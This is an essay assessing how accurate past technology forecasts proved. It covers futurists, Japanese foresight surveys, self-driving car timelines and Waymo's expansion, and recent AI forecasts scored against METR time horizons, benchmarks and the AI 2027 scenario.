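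Experts may recognise some of this optimism when they reconsider their forecasts. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that experts pushed back the dates for about 20 percent of topics by two or three years in the second round of questions. Some government forecasts may also not be meant as neutral predictions. *Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios* points out that many Japanese forecasts use roadmaps, whose main aim is to present "desired futures". Such a forecast may fail because nobody funded the future it described.

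### One list, scored at 86 percent and at 7 percent

Karnofsky (2022) and the programmer Dan Luu both looked at old predictions to see how much to trust long-range forecasts. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky thinks the record is fine, while Luu thinks it is mostly terrible.

Karnofsky wanted forecasters who were not famous for being right, and chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb Research, a consultancy, searched about a third of their nonfiction for predictions and scored those that looked at least thirty years ahead. Luu instead used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Many of their predictions were too vague or too far in the future to score, but Ray Kurzweil was right 7 percent of the time, Michio Kaku 3 percent and Patrick Dixon 10 percent.

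A hit rate means little without some idea of how hard the predictions were, and people who become famous as futurists have probably made bolder predictions than novelists who speculate on the side. Luu also scored a few people from memory, and admits this could bias the choice. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, was right every time, mostly by betting against other people's bold predictions.

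Karnofsky's figures leave out predictions that Arb Research marked as ambiguous or near misses. Counting them changes the result considerably.

| | Ambiguous cases count as wrong | Left out, as Karnofsky does | Ambiguous cases count as right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Asimov** | 35% | 44% | 56% |
| **Clarke** | 40% | 47% | 54% |
| **Heinlein** | 28% | 32% | 39% |

People can disagree about how to score even the clear cases. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb Research marked this wrong, and a reader objected in a comment on Karnofsky's essay. Yuri Gagarin orbited the earth twelve years after the prediction, so it was right unless Heinlein meant travel for ordinary passengers. Spicer later had a language model score an article by Asimov in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*. The model gave the same score as Arb Research on seven of the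 ten predictions that both had identified, and generally scored more harshly.

Kurzweil's record shows how far apart graders can be. One admirer counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by a year or two, for a total of 86 percent. Luu checked the same list and got 7 percent. The 12 near misses account for only 8 points of that gap, so most of it must come from how generously each grader read the predictions.

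On speed, the two reviews disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Most of the predictions in Karnofsky's sample had no clear date, so Arb Research usually filled in the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The resulting scores are therefore very weak evidence about whether Asimov expected developments too soon, though they are some evidence about whether he could foresee them. The two reviews overlap on Kurzweil, and both find that he expected developments too soon. Karnofsky calls him "too aggressive overall" and cites an assessment of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019, in which false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

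Luu attributes Kurzweil's errors to his habit of assuming that exponential growth will continue and then rounding the data up to fit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually, and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year annually. Luu puts the actual annual rise at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date for that milestone to 2029, 18 years later than he first forecast.

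### How general is the bias?

The evidence suggests that forecasters tend to expect technology too soon, but not that they always do. It is strongest for confident visionaries such as Kahn, Wiener and Kurzweil. Japan's experts also expected things too soon on balance, by a wide margin under strict grading and a modest one under lenient grading. However, Fye and colleagues found that early and late errors were balanced, forecasts of military technology did well, and Wise found that predicting no change was no safer than predicting change.

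These studies also don't count technologies that forecasters failed to predict at all, which is an important way of being too slow. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their own work and of the field. If a forecaster never thought of smartphones, there is no smartphone prediction to score. The second half of Amara's law, that people underestimate a technology's effects in the long run, may well be true in this sense, but scoring lists of predictions can't test it.

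Some forecasts appear to have failed even though technology advanced. Yokoo lists an international network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, that experts expected by 2004. It never came because something better took its place. People still got worldwide data connections, so this is poor evidence that communication technology advanced more slowly than experts thought.

The differences between fields are more consistent than the overall bias. Kott and Perconti's graders gave forecasts about sensing, computing and communication an average score of 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection 0.65. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, and Albright found the same for computers and communication. In Japan's 1977 survey, 42 percent of the information topics had fully come true by 1996, compared with 14 percent in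 energy and 5 percent in transport. NISTEP's panels cited cost as an obstacle in transport much more than in other fields.

The record therefore doesn't support applying a single pace multiplier to every forecast. A predicted date for a new energy or transport system is probably too early unless the forecaster allowed for such delays. A forecast that extends a steady trend in computing will probably have a smaller error, perhaps in either direction. Self-driving cars combine computing with transport, so the record of forecasts about them is a useful test of which field they resemble more.

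## Self-driving cars: a staged forecast tested

Driving automation is the best-documented case of people predicting when a technology would reach defined levels. SAE International published its levels of driving automation in 2014, and over the next few years carmakers, technology companies and researchers made dozens of predictions about when Level 3, 4 or 5 cars would be available. Most of the predicted dates have passed. The predictions were generally too early, as transport forecasts tend to be, and many were also wrong about which kind of vehicle would come first.

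### What researchers expected

In *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues collected predictions of when Americans would get automated passenger cars. They searched four databases up to September 2022, found 2,421 articles and reports, and read 633 in full. Only 100 contained a prediction, and most of those repeated someone else's. After tracing these to their origins, they had 67 predictions from 43 sources. Anyone who judged expert opinion by counting papers would have counted some predictions several times.

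Some sources predicted when self-driving technology would be ready, some when people could buy or use it, and some what share of cars would have it. The table covers the 27 predictions of when people could buy or use it, and uses the earliest year where a source gave a range.

| Level | Predictions | Median wait | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 5 years | 4–9 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 years | 0–9 |
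| 4 or 5 | 9 | 4 years | 0–12 |
| 5 | 8 | 13 years | 8–28 |

As a group, these forecasters expected little or no gap between Levels 3 and 4, which have the same median, and a long wait before Level 5. But the groups are tiny, and different people predicted dates for different levels, which produces some odd results. For example, the two sources that predicted when Level 4 technology would be ready had a median of 6.5 years, later than the median for having it on the market. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that people who predicted dates only for the technology were more cautious about adoption and preferred not to guess when it would start.

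### What companies promised

Agrawal and colleagues also listed 36 predictions by companies, mostly from press reports. They did not search for these systematically, so the list may favour predictions that made headlines. Sorting the predictions by the year they were made shows how the predicted dates changed.

| Made in | Predictions | Median wait | Median target year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
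| 2012–2015 | 6 | 6 years | 2020 |
| 2016–2017 | 16 | 4 years | 2021 |
| 2018–2022 | 14 | 2 years | 2022 |

The technology researcher Jameson Wetmore has remarked that for fifty years someone was always saying self-driving cars were twenty years away. The companies instead kept aiming for the early 2020s, so the wait shrank as the date approached.

Some of the promises also became more modest. In 2014 Google expected self-driving cars to be ubiquitous by 2019. In 2021 Ford expected to have a self-driving taxi business in Austin, Texas, by 2022, but in October 2022 it gave up developing fully self-driving cars. Tesla, however, kept predicting Level 5 autonomy. In 2017 it expected to reach Level 5 in two years, and in 2021 it expected to do so by the end of that year.

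By September 2022, 23 of the 36 predictions had failed and none had come true, according to Agrawal and colleagues. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reviews a separate list of twenty predictions by executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks counts none of them as fulfilled, even late.

A more generous grader would count at least one prediction as a success. In 2015 Ford predicted that self-driving cars would be available in limited areas by 2020, though not necessarily from Ford. In October 2020 Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. The prediction came true twelve weeks before the end of 2020 if taxis count, but it failed if Ford meant cars that people could buy.

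Some people in the industry learned from their failed forecasts. In 2014 the engineer Chris Urmson predicted that self-driving would be so common by 2019 that his son would never need a driving licence. In 2019 he predicted only that there might be thousands of automated cars on the road by 2024. The second forecast was much closer, as Waymo had 1,500 cars in May 2025.

### The experts who put the taxi last

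In *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems*, Underwood surveyed engineers and researchers, mostly from the car industry, in 2014. They expected automated freeway driving and automated shuttles in pedestrian zones within about five years. They expected cars that could drive themselves around cities to take about ten years, and driverless taxis at least fifteen. They agreed much less about the city cars and taxis than about freeway driving.

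Those waits imply dates of 2019, 2024, and 2029 or later. But Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, well before anyone could buy a car that drove itself around a city.

The survey defined its taxi as one that could travel to most places with nobody on board, and no taxi meets that standard yet. Waymo made the problem easier by choosing where to operate. A taxi company can refuse trips outside its area, but someone who buys a car expects to be able to drive it several states away. The experts ranked the products by how little human help each would need, but the size of the area each had to cover mattered at least as much.

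A few forecasters predicted this. Shladover's 2016 prediction that Level 4 would arrive within a decade while Level 3 struggled has held up well. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2018 that a car able to drive in any conditions without human help would never exist. His prediction can't be confirmed, but in January 2026 Brooks reported that nobody was claiming to have reached Level 5.

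### Brooks's predictions

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about driving, most of them in the form "no earlier than" a given year. He promised to review them every year until 2050. Many readers thought the predictions very pessimistic.

| Prediction | Date | Outcome so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in one major US city | Not before 2021 | Waymo opened in Phoenix in October 2020, with remote staff |
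| Such taxis in 10 major cities, using cars that people also drive | Not before 2025 | Waymo reached 10 areas in February 2026, with dedicated cars |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo was in 15 cities in October 2026 |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major city | Not before 2032 | Waymo came close in San Francisco by the end of 2024, with remote staff |
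| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | Between 2027 and 2031 | No city had plans by August 2026 |
| Electric cars reach 30 percent of US sales | Not before 2027 | Below 8.5 percent in 2025 |

A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year can fail only if the event happens before that year. If the event never happens, the prediction still counts as correct. Brooks's many successes therefore show that his dates were rarely too pessimistic, but not that they were close.

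Brooks admits that the predictions overall were "a little too optimistic". The electric car forecast will come true as worded, but sales are far below 30 percent. Brooks gave the predicted ban on human drivers both an earliest and a latest date, and now considers the latest date at serious risk of being missed.

Brooks's forecast was most clearly too pessimistic about taxis that can stop anywhere. At the start of 2025, Brooks acknowledged that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like the one predicted for 2032 or later, but did not concede that the forecast was wrong, because remote staff help the cars and Waymo often chooses where passengers get in and out.

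Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, then relaxed the rule about remote staff in August, but only for the prediction about fifty cities. That was generous, since it gave the prediction more ways to fail. If the relaxed rule applied to the rest of the list, the 2032 prediction would hold only because of Waymo's choice of stopping places. The prediction about the first taxi service would have failed by twelve weeks, if the Phoenix service counts.

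Brooks also declared the fifty-city prediction correct more than a year early. Brooks reasoned that Waymo would go from five cities to ten in 2026 and would then need to grow fivefold in 2027. But Waymo reached ten in February and was in fifteen by October, so it would need to grow a little more than threefold to reach fifty. That still looks unlikely, but the margin is smaller than Brooks thought. The margin also depends on how one counts cities, because one Waymo service area can include several of the hundred biggest, as the San Francisco Bay Area does.

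### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) announced in February that the company had opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on the same day, bringing its total to ten metropolitan areas. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) reported 14 cities in September, although new riders had to wait for an invitation. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, counts 15 at the end of October and lists 15 more American cities as next. According to the investor research site Sacra, Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in early November and was giving more than 500,000 rides a week.

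Waymo keeps its promises about opening in the next few cities better than its promises about scale. It promised to open in five new cities in 2026 and had done so by the end of February. But Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) quotes co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana predicting more than a million paid rides a week in the United States by the end of the year. Weekly rides were already above 400,000 in February but rose by only about 100,000 over the next nine months, so they would have to double in the last eight weeks of 2026 to reach a million.

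Other promises are harder to score. Waymo (2026) said in February that it was "laying the groundwork" for service in more than 20 additional cities that year, including London and Tokyo. Sending a few mapping cars to each city could satisfy that promise. Engadget's *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public* reports that London was unlikely to get public driverless rides in 2026 because of technical or regulatory delays. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report that Waymo also wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, which again means doubling within weeks.

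Its American rivals are far behind. General Motors shut down its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024, and Amazon's Zoox operates only in small areas. Brooks wrote that, as of August 2026, all of Tesla's taxis had a human driver on board or following in another car. Tesla was due to open a service with its purpose-built Cybercab on September 2, according to Internet Info Agency's *Waymo Launches Paid Autonomous Ride Service in Three Cities* (2026).

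China has driverless taxis on a similar scale. Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Trucks are at an earlier stage. Aurora, the company Urmson runs, started driverless freight trips between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request.

This is far less than researchers expected. Most of the market forecasts that Agrawal and colleagues found put automated vehicles at 10 to 25 percent of all cars by 2030, and one from 2017 predicted they would account for 95 percent of all miles driven by 2031. The United States has about 260 million cars, so 10 percent would be 26 million. To reach that from 4,000 by the end of 2030, the number would have to double every four months. Waymo's reported plan for 2027 would bring the number to 20,000.

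### The people behind the driverless car

Waymo's cars sometimes send questions to a remote employee, such as whether a traffic light is broken. This is compatible with Level 4 as long as the software does the driving, but Brooks objects that it isn't what companies were promising in 2017, and that paying remote helpers reduces the savings from having no driver.

How much it eats into them depends on how often the cars need help. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that people believed it was every few miles. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports figures from the state regulator that suggest much less. From July to September, Waymo's cars in California drove 33.3 million miles and made 161,824 stops in which the remote team helped, or one every 200 miles or so. (Cars may also ask questions without stopping, which could explain part of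 the difference.)

That is about 73 stops an hour across the state. If each took three minutes, four employees could handle the average load, so routine help must cost little. Problems arise when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but many sent requests for confirmation first. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

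Waymo also needs people on the street. Through an app called Honk, it pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open, which a taxi driver would do at no extra charge.

### More territory, few new levels

Since 2020, Waymo has stayed at Level 4 while expanding from one metropolitan area to fifteen cities. Lambert (2026) reported in October 2026 that it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five cities within a week. A chart of the highest SAE level in public use would be flat for these six years, even though Waymo grew from a local novelty to a service providing half a million rides a week.

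Level 3 cars have stayed rare, though they should have come before Level 4 if the levels were a sequence. Honda promised mass production by 2020 and began leasing 100 cars in Japan in 2021. In 2018, Mercedes-Benz promised a Level 3 feature for 2020. It began selling one for slow motorway traffic in Germany in 2022, after four years instead of two, which is a pace multiplier of 0.5. Neither company needed Level 3 as preparation for a taxi service, and Waymo never offered it to the public.

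The original idea of Level 5, a family car that goes wherever its owner says, has faded. Brooks notes that "self-driving car" now usually means a taxi. So driving has already split into two paths, with taxis that need no driver inside certain areas and private cars that nearly always need one. These paths could still converge if the areas grow to cover most of the country, but a forecast of "Level 5 by 2035" gives no way to tell how close that is.

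The area a service covers can also shrink. Waymo stopped driving on freeways on May 19, 2026, after several safety incidents, and began to return only at the end of July. Hubbard calculates that its California rides fell from about 315,000 a week in June to 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September.

A larger service area also does not necessarily mean more use. The area covered by Waymo's reports to the California regulator more than tripled in the third quarter, but rides fell by 3 percent and nearly half of the miles were driven without a passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were moving into position for new areas.

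### Why the dates were too early

Companies had reasons to promise early dates, which can attract investors and engineers. Agrawal and colleagues found that companies predicted a median wait of four years and published research predicted six, and they suggest financial interest as one cause. But much of that gap may come from the research predictions about Level 5. For Level 4 alone, the median was five years for researchers, 4.5 for companies predicting cars they would sell, and 3.5 for companies predicting taxis and deliveries. Researchers with nothing to sell were nearly as wrong as the companies, so incentives can't be the main explanation for the errors.

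The delay between demonstration and service explains more. Google gave its first driverless ride on a public road in Austin in 2015, and Waymo opened a public service there ten years later. Anyone who saw the ride and expected taxis within five years was right about the capability, but the technology still had to handle rare events that a car must get right. Brooks describes one from November 2025, when a Waymo tried three times to squeeze past a truck whose driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet, and Brooks had to stand in the car's way.

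Proving that self-driving cars are safe takes even longer than making them safe. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles, so by the same calculation as for single-pilot airliners, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars are at least as safe. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take sixty years to cover that distance. Waymo's cars in California now cover it in a little over two years.

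Companies can establish a lower rate of injuries much sooner, because injuries are common. Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles and had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. It estimates the difference at 841 crashes, which implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026. Waymo did this analysis itself, but the numbers are too large for luck to be a plausible explanation. Evidence therefore accumulates faster as fleets grow, which few of the early forecasts allowed for.

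A single bad crash can also end a company's programme. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and Cruise was not entirely open about it. General Motors suspended the service that year and never fully regained its lead in San Francisco.

Agrawal and colleagues consider inconsistent regulation the most critical barrier. Regulation clearly affects where the cars go. An approval in August let Waymo expand around San Francisco and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). According to Claims Journal, Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to paid rides in months, but progress is much slower where there are no rules for robotaxis. Regulation is a weaker explanation for the ten years in Austin, where Google was able to give a driverless ride at the start.

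Cost has probably mattered more for the size of the fleet than for the first launch. Alphabet, Google's parent company, combines Waymo's results with those of several smaller businesses, and Hong reports that this group lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. If Waymo accounted for half the loss, it lost nearly $160 per ride, although much of that would be spending on development and new cities. Few companies can sustain such losses for long, and Brooks thinks that if Waymo and Zoox both failed, driverless taxis in the United States would be delayed by many years.

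### How far this applies to software

Waymo has to buy and equip each additional car, and it prepares for months before it opens in a city. An AI agent that writes software needs no cars, sensors or depots. Once it works for one customer, its developer can offer it to thousands of others the same day if there is enough computing power. The part of the delay in driving that came from physical expansion should therefore not recur in software.

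Tolerance for error makes an even bigger difference. Waymo's cars in California stop for remote assistance about 4 times per 100 rides. OpenAI's agents still finish only a minority of their longer tasks without human help, yet OpenAI uses them for a large part of its work because programmers can usually catch and undo mistakes. A car that needed a human on most trips would be useless as a driverless taxi. Robotaxis are still far from mass use twelve years after SAE International published its levels, but a forecast that AI would take as long to spread in coding would be much too slow.

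The comparison with self-driving cars fits some kinds of software better than others. Code that controls a car's brakes or a bank's payments can do harm before anyone reverses it, and its failures may be too rare for testing to catch. Agents that write such code without review will need the kind of track record that Waymo spent a decade building. Forecasts for that work should include the time needed to collect that evidence, even if the agents are already good enough.

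AI companies have the same incentive to announce early dates, and counting levels has the same problem for AI agents as for cars. A company's agents could stay officially "supervised" for years while they went from fixing small bugs to building whole products. A forecaster who watched only for the end of supervision would miss most of that change, just as one who watched only Waymo's level, which stayed at 4, would miss most of its progress.

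## Forecasts of AI since 2022: where they ran fast and where slow

Nearly all forecasts about self-driving cars predicted them too early. Forecasts about AI that works with text, code and mathematics have a more mixed record, and since 2022 several groups have collected enough dated predictions to score. Most forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests. They have missed in both directions on revenue, public opinion and useful work.

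### A gold medal at 2.3 percent

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and the others were superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved so far, including four about AI tests. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the result AI achieved.

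| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups gave each of these results a probability below 50 percent. One miss at 2.3 percent could be bad luck, but the superforecasters' four probabilities multiply to about 3 in 100,000. That figure overstates their failure because the results were not independent. Better language models produced all four, so anyone who did not foresee that improvement would have underestimated all four.

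The same forecasters who underestimated AI overestimated progress in green technology. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Their errors on AI therefore did not come from a general tendency to underestimate technology. Older forecasts were also less accurate on energy than on computing.

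Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Even the median of everyone's forecasts did not beat extending the trend. This is partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Experts forecast AI more accurately than superforecasters did, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. On a question that resolves in 2030, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, and experts gave 9 percent.

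### Forecasts that expired early

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters new questions every month. In November and December 2025, it asked them to forecast AI's best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert forecast was 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent after the survey closed on December 20.

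The 33 percent score was only 5 problems out of 15, though it looks like five years of progress made almost at once. A reader pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem and together had solved three different ones, so the jump was smaller than the scores suggest. An AI that solves 14 percent of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about 5 percent of the time. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain such a score from any one model, but a record is the best score from many models, and some of those will have been lucky.

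Mathematics moved faster still. The panel's experts gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. This early result doesn't prove the 60 percent forecast wrong, but if the experts thought every year equally likely, they gave any single year only about 4 percent, and most of them probably gave the first years less.

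### Time horizons

Many recent forecasts about AI agents use METR's time horizon. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the human time at which the agent's fitted chance of success is 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon is shorter, because agents are more reliable on short tasks.

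METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's 50 percent horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each project, and the tasks had clear instructions and automatic scoring. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an engineer who knows the project well does in a day.

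In January 2026 the longest measured 50 percent horizon was about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance of staying below about 40. The long-run trend, a little under two doublings a year, would have given somewhat less than 20. Within six weeks METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, more than half of the doublings needed to get from 5 hours to 24. Cotra concluded in March that the forecast was much too conservative. But the measurement's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the new model might have been hardly better than the previous best, or already far beyond the forecast for December.

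The expert panel answered similar questions between April 20 and May 11. The best 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives even odds that AI will reach an 80 percent horizon of eight hours by 2030. If experts really expected 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2030, they expected only about 1.2 doublings in between, or around three years per doubling, after a period in which doublings took well under a year. Superforecasters said 2028, which still implies a sharp slowdown. If the horizon has instead doubled every four months since the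 Mythos measurement, it passed eight hours in about October 2026.

Nobody could have concluded that from METR's old tests with much confidence. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the tests in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The models did much worse on work that needs judgement. METR's staff asked them to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful.

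The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical specialists. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

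Each doubling of the time horizon may also not be an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, and some of the earlier growth in horizons required only small gains in ability. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to the one METR assumes, so the finding is a weaker objection to the more recent part of the trend.

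### What the panel means by AGI

The panel also forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The question defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

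The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. People often quote 2050 as the panel's date, but it leaves out the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including that gives about a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the overall even-odds date is around 2057. (This multiplies medians from different questions, so it is only approximate.)

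Because the criterion covers every occupation, the date depends on the last one in which AI surpasses people. A system that surpassed programmers, accountants and translators in 2028 would not meet it until the system also surpassed most judges and teachers at their desk work. The panel's date is therefore partly a forecast of how much time will separate the first occupations from the last, and an expert who gives 2050 might still expect software development to be almost fully automated within a few years.

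The panel underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, which is a reason to think its AGI date is also too late, but not a strong one. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views about long-term risks. Panel members have also been revising their views. In the summer of 2025, superforecasters most often rated AI as a likely "technology of the decade". By the spring of 2026, the most common rating was "technology of the century".

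### A survey about 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Many worked in AI, mostly for five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, so this group expected much faster progress than the expert panel did.

The research group Epoch AI compared median forecasts with the results. Pace multipliers make the errors comparable. For a score or a sum of money, the multiplier is the actual rise divided by the predicted rise, so a figure above 1 means the forecast was too slow.

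| | Start | Forecast | Result | Pace multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **FrontierMath** (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| **RE-Bench** (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| **SWE-bench Verified** (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| **OSWorld** (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| **Cybench** (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
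| **Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI** | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.3 |
| **Americans who call technology the top national problem** | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

The multipliers depend on the starting score. OpenAI's o3 model had just raised some of the records, and respondents who answered early saw the older scores. Starting from the older SWE-bench score of 55 percent raises that benchmark's multiplier from 0.6 to 0.8.

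The respondents' benchmark forecasts were good overall but least accurate on Cybench. Epoch AI thinks some respondents failed to extend the existing trend and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores in a field so close to hacking. Respondents also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

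Revenue was almost twice the forecast. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By that December, the three companies were probably earning about $6.4 billion a year. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from that base, and it grew nearly fivefold. Even people who expected AI to change the world within a few years did not expect customers to pay for it this quickly.

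### *AI 2027* against the calendar

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and has graded it several times since. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress on the things it could measure was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario was therefore too fast, with each step taking about one and a half times as long as projected.

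Individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. In the scenario, SWE-bench scores rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. Actual scores rose only to 74.5 percent, a fifth of the predicted gain. The scenario's stand-in for OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI itself reached that valuation by October, about six months after publication. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

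For time horizons, actual progress lagged the curve the project originally published, with a multiplier of 0.66, but matched the corrected curve, with a multiplier of 1.04. The project had drawn the original graph incorrectly, so it showed faster progress than the model predicted.

The 65 percent figure also depends on giving each category of prediction equal weight. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, because 7 of them concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The project preferred to weight the categories equally, arguing that computing power matters less than what AI does with it. That seems right, although different categories would have produced a different figure.

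Dividing a forecast's predicted wait by the multiplier gives an adjusted wait, and therefore a new date. *AI 2027* describes AI going from full coding automation at the start of 2027 to superintelligence during that year. The start of 2027 was 21 months away at publication. Dividing 21 by 0.65 gives about 32 months, which moves full coding automation to December 2027.

| Pace | Full coding automation (start of 2027 in the scenario) | Superhuman coder (March 2027) | Superintelligence (end of 2027) |
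| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **65%** | December 2027 | March 2028 | June 2029 |
| **75%** | August 2027 | October 2027 | December 2028 |
| **90%** | March 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |

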